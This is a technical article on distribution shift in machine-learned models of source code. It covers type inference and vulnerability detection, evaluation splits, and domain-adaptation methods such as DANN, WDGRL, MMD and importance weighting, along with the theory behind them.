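# Distribution shift in machine-learned models of source code: losses across application domains and remedies

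## What changes when a code model meets a different kind of software

A code model is a machine-learned program that takes source code and predicts something about it, such as a good name for a function, a sentence describing what the function does, or whether it contains a security flaw. The model learns to do this from a large body of existing code, called its training data, and it usually makes more mistakes on software unlike that data. Researchers call the mismatch distribution shift. Older papers mostly use the term "dataset shift", and Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found six other names in use, including "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points".

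Type inference in Python makes a convenient example. Python developers may annotate a variable or parameter with its data type, but they don't have to, and many leave the annotation out. Here is a small function for a website built with Flask, a popular web framework, as it appears in Runestone Academy's *Routing*:

```python
@app.route('/user/<username>')
def show_user_profile(username):
    return f'User {username}'
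```

Nothing in the text states the type of `username`. It is a string: Flask cuts it out of the web address, and according to Pallets' *URL Routing*, the documentation of Flask's routing library, a variable part of an address is a string unless the developer asks for something else. Now compare a function from a scientific project:

```python
def standardise(data):
    return (data - data.mean()) / data.std()
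```

Here `data` is most likely a `numpy.ndarray`, the array type of NumPy, Python's basic library for numerical work.

Mir, Latoškinas and colleagues (2021), in *Type4Py*, built a neural network that makes such guesses from three kinds of clue: the names of the parameter and its function, the statements that use the parameter, and the types that the file's imports make available. The network turns the clues into a point in a many-dimensional space, where training has pushed parameters of the same type together and parameters of different types apart. For a new parameter, the system finds the nearest points from the training data and takes a vote among their types, with more weight for the closer ones. (Learned systems no longer lead on this task. *Typify* (2026), a tool that infers types by analysing the program without running it, is more accurate than the earlier deep-learning systems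 it was up against, and about ten times as fast as one of them, HiTyper.)

Suppose the training data consist of Flask projects and the user works on NumPy projects. The Flask projects are then the source domain and the NumPy projects the target domain. Write *x* for the clues and *y* for the right type. Each domain has a joint distribution P(*x*, *y*), which records how often every combination of clues and type occurs, and distribution shift means that

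P_train(*x*, *y*) ≠ P_test(*x*, *y*).

That definition comes from Moreno-Torres and colleagues. Gruner, Sonnekalb and colleagues (2022) adopted it in *Cross-Domain Evaluation of a Deep Learning-Based Type Inference System*, where they ran this experiment on Type4Py.

### Kinds of shift

The inequality covers any difference, so it gives little guidance on what to do. The joint distribution factors in two ways, as P(*y*|*x*)P(*x*) or P(*x*|*y*)P(*y*), and researchers usually classify shifts by which factor changes.

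Covariate shift changes P(*x*), the distribution of inputs, but not P(*y*|*x*). Calls such as `np.linalg.norm(v)` are rare in web code and common in numerical code, but a parameter used this way is an array in both. A model trained on Flask projects has had few examples from which to learn this link between usage and type.

Prior-probability shift, also called label shift, changes P(*y*), the proportions of the classes, while the inputs within each class stay the same. Gruner and colleagues found `bool`, `int`, `float` and `numpy.ndarray` much more often in scientific code, and strings, `Optional[str]` (a string or nothing) and `dict` more often in web code. If functions that take a dictionary look the same in both domains and scientific projects merely have fewer of them, the shift is purely a label shift, and a model trained on web code will predict `dict` too often when the code is ambiguous.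 MIT's lecture notes *6.7900 Fall 2024* (2024) show that, if the new proportions are known, this can be corrected by multiplying the model's probability for each class by P_test(*y*)/P_train(*y*) and rescaling the results to sum to one.

Under concept shift the same input deserves a different label: P(*y*|*x*) changes. Take this function:

```python
def scale(x, factor):
    return x * factor
```

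The variable `x` may be a price in an online shop, and therefore a `float`, but an array in a simulation. How much concept shift a model faces depends on how much context it receives. Type4Py's inputs include imported types, so a NumPy import would distinguish the two cases, and the apparent concept shift would become a difference between inputs.

Vulnerability detectors that receive one function at a time can't see the surrounding program. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) reports an attempt to invent, for each of 90 functions labelled secure, a surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable, which succeeded for 82 of them. This shows that a function's own text seldom determines whether it is vulnerable. Because the surrounding programs were invented, the result doesn't measure how often a function is secure in one real project and vulnerable in another.

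Finally, the target domain may contain unseen classes, labels that never occur in the training data. A collection of Flask projects may well include no parameter of type `scipy.sparse.csr_matrix`, and it certainly lacks the classes that a physics group has defined for its own simulation. Type4Py can't predict such a type, because no point in its space carries that label. Gruner and colleagues found 15,177 different types in their web projects and 27,611 in their scientific ones, with only 3,755 in common. Unseen classes could be considered the extreme case of prior-probability shift, where P_train(*y*) is zero, but it makes sense to treat them separately because the arithmetic repair for that shift would require dividing by zero.

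Real software rarely involves only one kind of shift. Moving from Flask to NumPy changes the names, the calls, the type frequencies and the set of types at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which both factors change because they considered them rare and "impossible to solve", but such cases seem normal for code from two application areas.

The definitions can also overlap. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the same change can satisfy the usual conditions for both covariate shift and prior-probability shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues avoid this overlap by adding a causal condition, which limits covariate shift to problems where the inputs determine the class and prior-probability shift to problems where the class determines the inputs. Type inference doesn't fit neatly into either category. A developer who has decided that a parameter will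 be an array will name and use it accordingly, but developers also add annotations to code written years earlier.

Unlabelled data won't settle which kind of shift has occurred either. If the target code is full of NumPy calls, that could reflect a new mix of inputs (covariate shift) or a larger share of arrays (prior-probability shift). *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, the two can't be distinguished from the data alone, so an analyst has to assume one or the other.

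### Precision, recall and a change in class proportions

Prior-probability shift can sharply lower a model's score even when its ability to recognise each class is unchanged. For a detector that flags vulnerable functions, recall is the share of vulnerable functions it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe functions it flags. Precision is the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and lies closer to the lower of the two.

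Let recall be 80% and the false-alarm rate 5%. Both stay fixed under pure prior-probability shift, because the inputs within each class don't change. Now run the detector on 10,000 functions from a code base where 10% are vulnerable, and on 10,000 from one where 1% are:

| Share vulnerable | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
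| 10% | 800 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 64.0% | 80% | 71.1% |
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 13.9% | 80% | 23.7% |

In the second code base about six alarms in seven are false. Accuracy, the share of all functions that the detector classifies correctly, actually goes up, from 93.5% to 94.9%, since safe functions are easy to get right and there are more of them. The general formula, which Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, derive from Bayes' theorem, is

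precision = recall × π / (recall × π + false-alarm rate × (1 − π)),

where π is the share of positives.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) evaluates one detector, which is not a code model, on three pools of data. In two of them, positives made up 100% and 82% of the items, and precision averaged 0.955. In the third, positives made up 10.5% and precision was 0.183, close to the 0.177 the formula predicts.

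Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, works out the same dependence for F1, and Brabec and colleagues show that two classifiers can swap rank when π changes. So without knowing the class proportions in both test sets, one cannot conclude from a lower F1 in a new domain that the model recognises anything less well.

When a model predicts thousands of types instead of two classes, a single F1 score has to be an average across types. Gruner and colleagues compute F1 from the system's top suggestion and weight each type by its number of examples, so the score depends heavily on `str` and `int` and hardly at all on a type with three examples.

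### Where one domain ends and another begins

Software does not divide naturally into domains. Gruner and colleagues divided it by application area. They chose web development and scientific computing because these were the most common uses of Python in a survey of more than 23,000 of the language's developers and enthusiasts. They classed a project as web development if it depended on Flask and as scientific computing if it depended on NumPy. This rule is workable but rough, because some projects depend on both.

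In *Exploring Distributional Shifts in Large Language Models for Code Analysis*, Arakelyan, Das and colleagues (2023) divided code by ownership instead, using organisation, project and module (the lowest-level folder that holds the file). Modules sit within projects and projects within organisations, whereas an application area can span several of each. Narrow domains also contain little data. Only 100 of the 25,268 folders in the study's JavaScript training data hold enough functions (about a hundred) for an experiment. Other studies, surveyed by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*, divide code by developer, period, vocabulary, syntax or programming language.

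Project boundaries matter even in research that isn't about domains, because they affect how researchers test models. Researchers usually split a dataset at random into a training set and a test set. If they split it by file, files from the same project can end up in both sets. Such files share variable names and coding habits, as *Empirical Study of Transformers for Source Code* (2020) notes, and *code2seq* (2018) describes method names that "leak" from one file to the next. A model tested this way may have learned that `acct` means an `Account` object in one project, which doesn't help it with other projects. In type inference, a file-level split also hides the problem of unseen classes, because types defined within a project appear in both sets. A project-level split assigns all of a project's files to the same set, so names specific to a training project don't carry over into the test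 set. It doesn't catch code that developers have copied between projects, which requires a separate search for duplicates.

Code models can score much lower on projects they were not trained on. In *Recommendations for Datasets for Source Code Summarization*, LeClair and McMillan (2019) trained the same model to describe Java methods, using four random splits by project and four by individual method. Its average BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a human-written description, was 17.41 when they split by project and 23.02 when they split by method. In *JavaVulBench*, Szolnoki and Antal (2026) compared a random split with a project-level one for four fine-tuned vulnerability detectors. F1 was between 9 and 42 percentage points lower with the project-level split. CodeBERT did worst, with an F1 of zero, because it labelled every function in the unfamiliar projects safe. Gruner and colleagues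 also saw the effect in type inference.

Splitting within projects is sometimes appropriate, though. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization*, match each split to a kind of user. A developer who has commented half of her methods and wants a model to comment the rest can train it on her own project, and a mixed split reproduces her situation. A developer whose project has no comments must rely on other people's code, which calls for a split by project. A score from the first situation can mislead when used to predict performance in the second. Of the 18 papers that Nie and colleagues reviewed, 15 used the mixed split.

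### With and without target labels

Only one of the two developers has target labels, which are correct answers for examples from the target domain. Remedies for distribution shift also differ in whether they require these labels.

Someone with labelled examples from the target domain can fine-tune an existing model, which means continuing its training on those examples, starting from the parameters learned on the source domain. The model predicts types for a small batch of annotated NumPy code, a loss function measures how far the predictions are from the annotations, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. These steps repeat with each new batch. Some of the labelled target code should stay out of this loop, part of it for deciding when to stop and part for measuring the result.

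Because the labels are direct evidence about P_test(*y*|*x*), fine-tuning can in principle correct concept shift, and it can introduce types that the source domain lacked. It may also make the model somewhat worse on the source domain, a trade-off that Shi and colleagues stress.

The main obstacle is a shortage of labels. They are easier to get for type inference, because some developers annotate their code anyway. To label vulnerabilities, Szolnoki and Antal had to trace published security reports to the commits that fixed the flaws. A young project may also have very little code to label. Arakelyan and colleagues, who fine-tuned on 8, 16 or 32 examples, note that a new repository or module can easily have fewer than 32 functions in total.

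Unlabelled target code is easy to obtain because the user already has the project. Unsupervised domain adaptation combines it with labelled code from the source domain. One approach gives more weight to source examples that resemble target code. Another is feature alignment, used by DANN and WDGRL, which trains the network so that its internal representations of the two domains have similar distributions.

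Any such method has to make up for the missing labels with assumptions. One, given in the MIT notes, is that both domains have the same set of classes, which isn't true of Flask and NumPy projects. These methods also have settings to choose. The usual way is to try several and keep whichever scores best on labelled validation data, but the user has none. If an experimenter tunes an "unsupervised" method with target labels, its intended user could not reproduce the result. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of adaptation methods on images, text and other data, found that many papers don't validate their settings properly and so overestimate how well their methods work.

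## How DANN and WDGRL align two domains without target labels

Feature alignment starts from an ordinary neural network, made up of a feature extractor and a label predictor. The feature extractor turns an input *x* into a vector *h* of perhaps a hundred numbers, its features, and the label predictor turns *h* into a probability for each class. If the network was trained only on Flask projects, the extractor may map many NumPy functions to regions of the feature space that contained hardly any Flask functions during training. The label predictor's output in those regions is more or less arbitrary.

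Alignment methods add a third part, which measures how differently the features of the two domains are distributed. Training then adjusts the extractor to reduce this difference, while the label predictor continues to learn from the annotated Flask code. The third part only needs to know which domain each function came from, so NumPy functions can take part without type annotations. The total loss is

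L = L_y + λ L_align,

where L_y is the error on the source labels, L_align is the measured difference and λ is the alignment weight. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training on the source domain. L_y is essential, because an extractor that maps every input to the same point aligns the domains perfectly and is useless, as Peng and Zhang (2020) point out in *Weighed Domain-Invariant Representation Learning for Cross-domain Sentiment Analysis*.

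The two losses can conflict. A call to `.mean()` suggests both that a value is an array and that the code comes from a scientific project, so dropping this clue from the features would reduce L_align but might increase L_y. Whether training removes the clue depends on the value of λ.

### DANN

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, measure the difference with a second classifier, the domain classifier, which receives *h* and estimates the probability that the example comes from the target domain. Its loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct domain, and L_d is the average loss on source examples plus the average loss on target examples. L_d is 0 if the classifier can tell the domains apart perfectly, and 2 log 2, or about 1.39, if the features contain no information about the domain, because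 the classifier can then do no better than answer 50% every time.

DANN therefore trains the extractor to raise L_d. With θ_f, θ_y and θ_d for the parameters of the extractor, the label predictor and the domain classifier, the objective is

min over θ_f, θ_y of max over θ_d of [ L_y(θ_f, θ_y) − λ L_d(θ_f, θ_d) ].

Because of the minus sign, maximising over θ_d lowers L_d, so the domain classifier keeps learning to tell the domains apart as the features change. It needs to keep learning because a badly trained classifier can have a high L_d even when the two domains' features differ.

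One training step goes as follows:

1. The program draws a batch. In the image experiments this was 128 examples, half of them labelled source examples and half unlabelled target examples.
2. The extractor computes *h* for all 128.
3. The label predictor classifies the 64 source examples, and a comparison with their labels gives L_y.
4. The domain classifier guesses the domain of all 128, which gives L_d.
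5. Backpropagation works out how each parameter affects the losses, and the optimiser updates the parameters with learning rate μ:

```
θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_y
θ_d ← θ_d − μ ∂L_d/∂θ_d
θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f)
```

Only the second minus sign in the last line is unusual. Deep-learning libraries are built to lower losses, and lowering L_y + L_d would train the extractor to make the domains easier to tell apart. Ganin and colleagues instead put a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier. In the forward direction it passes *h* on unchanged, and in the backward direction it multiplies the gradient by −1. A single ordinary backward pass then produces all three updates. (In the first version, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), the layer multiplies by −λ.)

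In the image experiments λ rose during training according to

λ = 2 / (1 + exp(−10*p*)) − 1,

where *p* is the fraction of training completed. This gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point. The domain classifier's early gradients are mostly noise, and a small λ limits their effect on the extractor.

Type4Py has no label predictor of this kind, since it looks up the nearest training points. DANN could still work with it in principle. Ganin and colleagues also applied DANN to a system that recognises pedestrians by comparing images, replacing L_y with a loss on pairs of examples.

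With synthetic images of numbers as the source and photographs of house numbers as the target, DANN closed almost 80% of the performance gap between training on the source alone and training on labelled target images.

### Why Wasserstein distance

When a domain classifier becomes too accurate, the feature extractor receives little gradient to learn from. For a single example, the derivative of the domain loss with respect to the classifier's raw output is *q* − *d*, where *q* is the estimated probability of the target domain and *d* is 1 for a target example and 0 for a source example. For a NumPy function from the target domain, the derivative is −0.5 at *q* = 0.5 but only −0.001 at *q* = 0.999, so the gradient reaching the extractor is 500 times weaker, other things being equal. The examples furthest from the other domain then contribute the least to alignment. *Wasserstein Distance Guided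 Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2017) introduced WDGRL, which was designed to avoid this problem.

The same difficulty appears in the quantity that DANN minimises. With the best possible domain classifier, as Peng and Zhang note, this is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two feature distributions P and Q,

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q)/2.

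KL(P‖M) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(P/M) over points drawn from P.

Suppose *h* is a single number, equal to 0 for every source example and 3 for every target example. M then puts half its mass on each point, so KL(P‖M) = log(1/½) = log 2. KL(Q‖M) is the same, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2, or 0.693, which is its maximum. The divergence is still 0.693 if the target examples move to 2, or even to 0.1. It drops only when the points coincide, so its gradient is zero while they are apart, and gradient descent can't use it to bring them together.

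The Wasserstein distance is the lowest cost of moving one distribution onto the other, where cost is mass times distance. Here all the mass has to travel 3 units, so the distance is 3, and it shrinks steadily as the points approach each other:

| Position of target examples | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.693 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.1 |
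| 0 | 0 | 0 |

In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) made this argument using the example of two parallel lines, to explain why networks that generate images are hard to train. The argument describes an extreme case, since the features of two code domains will usually overlap and a real domain classifier is rarely perfect. Shen and colleagues constructed an artificial dataset on which DANN fails and WDGRL succeeds, but they call that experiment "rather restrictive".

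### WDGRL

Searching through all the ways to move the mass is impractical, so WDGRL uses an equivalent definition of the Wasserstein distance:

W(P, Q) = max over *f* of [ average of *f* under P − average of *f* under Q ],

where *f* can be any function whose slope never exceeds 1. In the example, *f*(*h*) = −*h* reaches the maximum, since *f*(0) − *f*(3) = 3. Without the limit on the slope, −100*h* would give 300 and there would be no maximum at all.

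A small network called the domain critic takes the role of *f*. It gives each feature vector a score, which can be any number, and L_wd is the average score of the source examples minus the average score of the target examples. To keep the slope near 1, Shen and colleagues add a gradient penalty,

L_grad = (‖∇*f*(*ĥ*)‖ − 1)²,

which they compute at the source features, at the target features and at random points on the lines between them. Arjovsky and colleagues had instead clipped every weight of the critic to a small range, which they themselves called a "clearly terrible way" to limit the slope. The penalty is a soft constraint, so L_wd only estimates the true distance.

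The full objective is

min over θ_f, θ_y of { L_y + λ max over θ_w of [ L_wd − γ L_grad ] },

where θ_w stands for the critic's parameters and γ, set to 10, is the weight of the penalty. Unlike DANN, WDGRL alternates between two kinds of step. For each batch of 32 source and 32 target examples, the optimiser first updates the critic five times while the extractor stays fixed. It then updates the extractor and the label predictor once, to lower L_y and the estimated distance. The penalty plays no part in this second step, because its only purpose is to regulate the critic.

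In the one-dimensional example, the critic's scores fall from left to right. Lowering L_wd means lowering the source scores and raising the target scores, which moves the source examples right and the target examples left until they meet. Every example has the same weight in L_wd, however far it is from the other domain. Extra critic updates make the gradients more reliable, whereas extra training of DANN's domain classifier can make its gradients vanish. The extra critic updates also take time, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that WDGRL is slower than DANN.

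### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no third network, and nothing in it has to be trained against the extractor. It is a formula that the program applies directly to the features in a batch. For source features *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ and target features *g*₁, …, *g*ₘ,

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(*g*ᵢ, *g*ⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(*h*ᵢ, *g*ⱼ).

Each sum runs over all pairs, and k is a measure of similarity called a kernel. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. The formula adds the average similarity within each domain and subtracts twice the average similarity between the domains. If the two sets of features are the same, the terms cancel and MMD² is 0. Otherwise, ordinary gradient descent can lower MMD² together with L_y.

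MMD depends heavily on the width σ. For the points at 0 and 3, σ = 1 gives an MMD² of 1.98, just below the maximum of 2. The curve is almost flat there, with a slope of 0.07, so MMD shares some of the weakness of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With σ = 3, the slope is 0.40. Shen and colleagues avoided picking one width by combining 19 kernels, with widths from a millionth to a million.

They compared the three methods on several datasets. These are average accuracies in percent:

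| Task | No adaptation | MMD | DANN | WDGRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews, positive or negative | 77.8 | 81.2 | 80.7 | 82.4 |
| Photographs of objects | 85.4 | 92.0 | 87.7 | 92.7 |
| Spam filtering | 75.6 | 87.0 | 87.0 | 89.9 |
| Newsgroup topics | 83.4 | 94.1 | 95.5 | 95.8 |

WDGRL has the best average in every row, but it beats the simpler and cheaper MMD by only 0.7 to 2.9 points.

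### Choosing the alignment weight

For all of these figures, Shen and colleagues tried a grid of settings for each method, including different values of λ, and reported the best result. A user without target labels couldn't have known which settings gave that result.

Ganin and colleagues had used the same collection of product reviews but chose λ without target labels for that experiment. DANN beat the same network without adaptation on 9 of 12 pairs of domains, but raised average accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.3%. It gained 2.9 points in Shen and colleagues' experiment. The networks and training procedures also differed, so the method of choosing λ may not explain the whole difference in gains.

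Ganin and colleagues choose λ by reverse validation. For each candidate value, they train a model from source to target and use it to label the target examples. They then train a second model in the opposite direction on those predicted labels and test it on held-out source examples. They keep the λ with the lowest error, on the assumption that bad labels seldom produce a good second model. This procedure can miss consistent mistakes, though. If alignment matches the arrays of one domain with the dictionaries of the other, training in the opposite direction reverses the mismatch, and the error stays low.

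SKADA-Bench, by Lalou and colleagues, tests this and other label-free scores on 20 methods that don't train a deep network, across 51 pairs of domains. Circular validation, which works on the same principle, had the highest correlation with true target accuracy, at 0.71. Accuracy on source examples, weighted toward those that resemble the target, had a correlation of 0.56. Three other scores, including one based on how confident the model's predictions are, had correlations of 0.06 or less. Even when one of the two best scores was close to 1, true accuracy could be anywhere between 50% and 100%. Some methods lost up to 10% in accuracy when the choice was based on label-free scores instead of target labels.

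With settings chosen this way, adaptation lowered average accuracy more often than it raised it. Across the 153 combinations of method and dataset in the benchmark's main results for real data, accuracy was higher with adaptation in 45, lower in 76 and the same to two decimals in 32, though many of these differences are too small to be statistically significant. The safest methods were simple. CORAL, which matches the variances and covariances of the two domains, improved accuracy on five of the eight datasets and reduced it on none, and a linear form of optimal transport improved it on six and reduced it on none. If anything, these results slightly overstate how well the methods perform, because Lalou and colleagues gave each method the label-free score that had worked best for it on the same datasets.

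They also tested deep methods on four of the datasets. WDGRL isn't among them, but DeepJDOT also relies on optimal transport, the theory behind the Wasserstein distance, and DAN uses MMD. Accuracies are in percent:

| Method | Digits | Office objects (Office31) | Household and office objects (Office Home) | Brain signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 85 | 77 | 58 | 54 |
| DAN | 86 | 75 | 56 | 53 |
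| DANN | 90 | 79 | 59 | 41 |
| DeepJDOT | 90 | 82 | 62 | 54 |
| Trained on target labels | 98 | 96 | 83 | 56 |

DANN improved performance on the three image datasets but seriously reduced it on brain signals, where there was little training data. Lalou and colleagues describe DANN as hard to validate and say that a suitable setup is difficult to determine from one setting to the next.

Other comparisons suggest that the choice of settings causes much of the problem. In *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), DANN with settings chosen using target labels beat no adaptation on all 12 pairs of image domains in one dataset, averaging 57.2% accuracy against 50.3%. When settings were chosen using label-free scores, adaptation methods in many cases did worse than no adaptation. Yet tuning on target labels has been standard practice. *Unsupervised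 Domain Adaptation* (2021) found it in most of the official code repositories it examined, whatever the accompanying paper said, and in *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025), the accuracy reported for every competing method is still its best according to the target labels.

Better label-free scores have narrowed the gap somewhat. In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) train many models with different methods and values of λ, then use each of several scores to select candidates. They average the candidates' predictions and keep the single model that agrees most with this average. On brain scans and chest X-rays, this approach reached 84.5% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for the best individual score and 90.8% for a choice based on target labels.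 The 90.8% figure is probably too high, because the same labelled images were used both to pick the best of more than a thousand saved models and to measure its accuracy.

Someone with several labelled source domains could also hold one out as a stand-in for the target. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) tested a rule of this kind for models trained without any target data. The rule did better than ordinary validation on the pooled source domains for five target domains and worse for nine, with an average difference of 0.1 points.

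The remaining option is to label a few target examples only to choose the settings. *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) cites a study in which researchers labelled 300 by hand for this purpose. Those labels make it much easier to choose λ, but a user with 300 labelled functions could also fine-tune on them, so alignment would have to beat fine-tuning as well as no adaptation.

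## What theory promises, and why unequal class frequencies matter

The case for feature alignment rests largely on a theorem about classifiers with two classes. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every classifier *h* in a given set H satisfies

ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½ d(S, T) + ε_joint.

Here ε_T(*h*) is the target error, the share of target examples that *h* gets wrong, and ε_S(*h*) is the source error. H could be all the classifiers that a network can become by changing its parameters. (The full theorem adds an allowance for estimating d from a finite sample.)

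The divergence d(S, T) compares the two domains by how often pairs of classifiers in H disagree on each. For any pair, ½ d is at least the gap between the share of source examples they disagree on and the share of target examples they disagree on, and it equals the largest such gap over all pairs. If two classifiers disagree on 5% of Flask functions and 45% of NumPy functions, ½ d is at least 40 percentage points. Computing d requires no labels because it only compares classifiers with each other.

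The best joint error, ε_joint, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that a single classifier in H can reach. Concept shift raises it because a classifier given only `return x * factor` can't be right in both an online shop and a simulation if the correct label differs between them.

To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the classifier that reaches ε_joint. Wherever *h* is wrong on the target, either *h*\* is wrong too or the two disagree, so ε_T(*h*) is at most ε_T(*h*\*) plus their disagreement on the target. That disagreement exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most ½ d. When they disagree on a source example, one of them must be wrong, so their disagreement there is at most ε_S(*h*) + ε_S(*h*\*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

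DANN and WDGRL lower the source error through ordinary training and the divergence through alignment. Neither does anything to lower the best joint error, which nobody can measure without target labels. Alignment can even raise this error, because it changes the features the label predictor uses, and the relevant joint error is the best one achievable on those features.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and are positive above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1½. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" classifies every input correctly, so the best joint error is 0. A feature extractor that adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs aligns the domains perfectly,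 since both then fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly. But the source positives now lie above ½ and the target positives below it. Any answer a classifier gives at a point is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other. Its two error rates sum to 100%, so a classifier that makes no mistakes on the source gets every target example wrong.

The theory also covers training with some target labels. Ben-David and colleagues worked out how to weight source and target examples to minimise their bound. Above a certain number of labelled target examples, the best weight for the source data is zero, however much of it there is. That number is the complexity of H (its VC dimension) divided by the square of the total divergence, which includes ε_joint. It came to about 3,130 with values chosen to resemble their product-review data. The threshold is derived from the bound rather than the error itself,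 so it is only a rough guide to when source data stop being useful.

### The proxy A-distance

Computing d exactly would mean searching through all pairs of classifiers. Researchers usually estimate the distance between domains with the proxy A-distance instead. They train a classifier to tell source from target examples on part of the unlabelled data and measure its error rate ε on the rest. The formula, as given in *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014), is

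proxy A-distance = 2(1 − 2ε).

The proxy is 0 if the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 if it makes no mistakes. An error rate of 10% gives 1.6. The result depends on the classifier, and Ganin and colleagues used either a linear support vector machine or a neural network. A weak classifier can miss a real difference, and even the best one in H would give only a lower limit for d, so the bound is no longer guaranteed if the proxy replaces d.

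A small distance is no proof of good features either. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, an earlier paper, trained a program to label words as nouns, verbs and so on in the *Wall Street Journal* and applied it to biomedical abstracts. They compared three sets of features:

| Features | Proxy A-distance | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|
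| Original features | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random combinations of them | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.211 | 21.6% |

By the formula, a distance of 1.796 means the domain classifier was wrong about 5% of the time, and 0.223 means about 44%. Random combinations made the two kinds of text almost indistinguishable, but they also lost much of the information about grammar, and the error more than doubled. Structural correspondence learning, which relates features to words common in both domains, brought the domains just as close together but lowered the error.

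Distance can also be a poor guide to losses on source code. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) found that moving to new projects hurt detectors' reliability far more than the measured distance would suggest. Under the bound, when the source error is low, a large loss at a small distance is possible only if the best joint error is high or the measure has missed part of the divergence.

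### Importance weighting for covariate shift

If only one factor of the joint distribution changes, there are corrections that are exact in principle and don't involve alignment. Under pure covariate shift, P(*y*|*x*) is the same in both domains, and the correction is importance weighting. Write ℓ(*x*, *y*) for the model's loss on an example. Then

average target loss

= Σ P_T(*x*) P(*y*|*x*) ℓ(*x*, *y*)

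= Σ [P_T(*x*)/P_S(*x*)] P_S(*x*) P(*y*|*x*) ℓ(*x*, *y*).

The last line is an average over the source domain, with each example weighted by *w*(*x*) = P_T(*x*)/P_S(*x*). Training on labelled source examples with these weights therefore minimises the target loss, given enough data. MIT's lecture notes also show how to get the weights from a domain classifier. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of source and target examples and assigns *x* probability *q* of coming from the target, then *w*(*x*) = *q*/(1 − *q*). For example, a Flask function that the classifier scores as 80% likely to be scientific code gets a weight of 4.

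*Stratified Learning* (2021) notes that every input that can occur in the target domain must also be possible in the source domain. If no Flask project calls `np.linalg.norm`, there is no example of that call to give more weight to.

Thin overlap also causes trouble. Suppose 10 of 1,000 source functions use NumPy, while half of all target functions do. Each of the 10 gets a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and each of the others gets 0.5/0.99, or about 0.51. The 10 then carry half the total weight, and one wrong annotation among them counts as much as 99 elsewhere. A common compromise, which *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses, is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of ½, the 10 functions carry only 9% of the weight, so the result is more stable but the correction is incomplete. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application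 to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), the problem is avoided in much of the theory by assuming that the weights have an upper limit or are known exactly.

Deep networks add two difficulties. First, the weights may stop mattering. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated earlier experiments and found that weighting had a clear effect early in training, which then faded. This is probably because a large network eventually fits nearly all its training examples, whatever their weights. Second, the weights are hard to estimate for complex inputs. In *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020) describe a circular problem in which good weights require good features, but good features come from a classifier trained with good weights. Their method alternates between estimating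 the weights and training the classifier, and it compared well with other methods in their experiments on three datasets.

### Recovering the class proportions

Correcting a model's probabilities for pure prior-probability shift requires the class proportions of the target domain. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate these proportions from the model's predictions. They first use held-out source data to compute a confusion matrix, which records how often the model predicts each class for examples of each true class. Under this kind of shift, the inputs within each class have the same distribution in both domains, so these rates also hold in the target domain.

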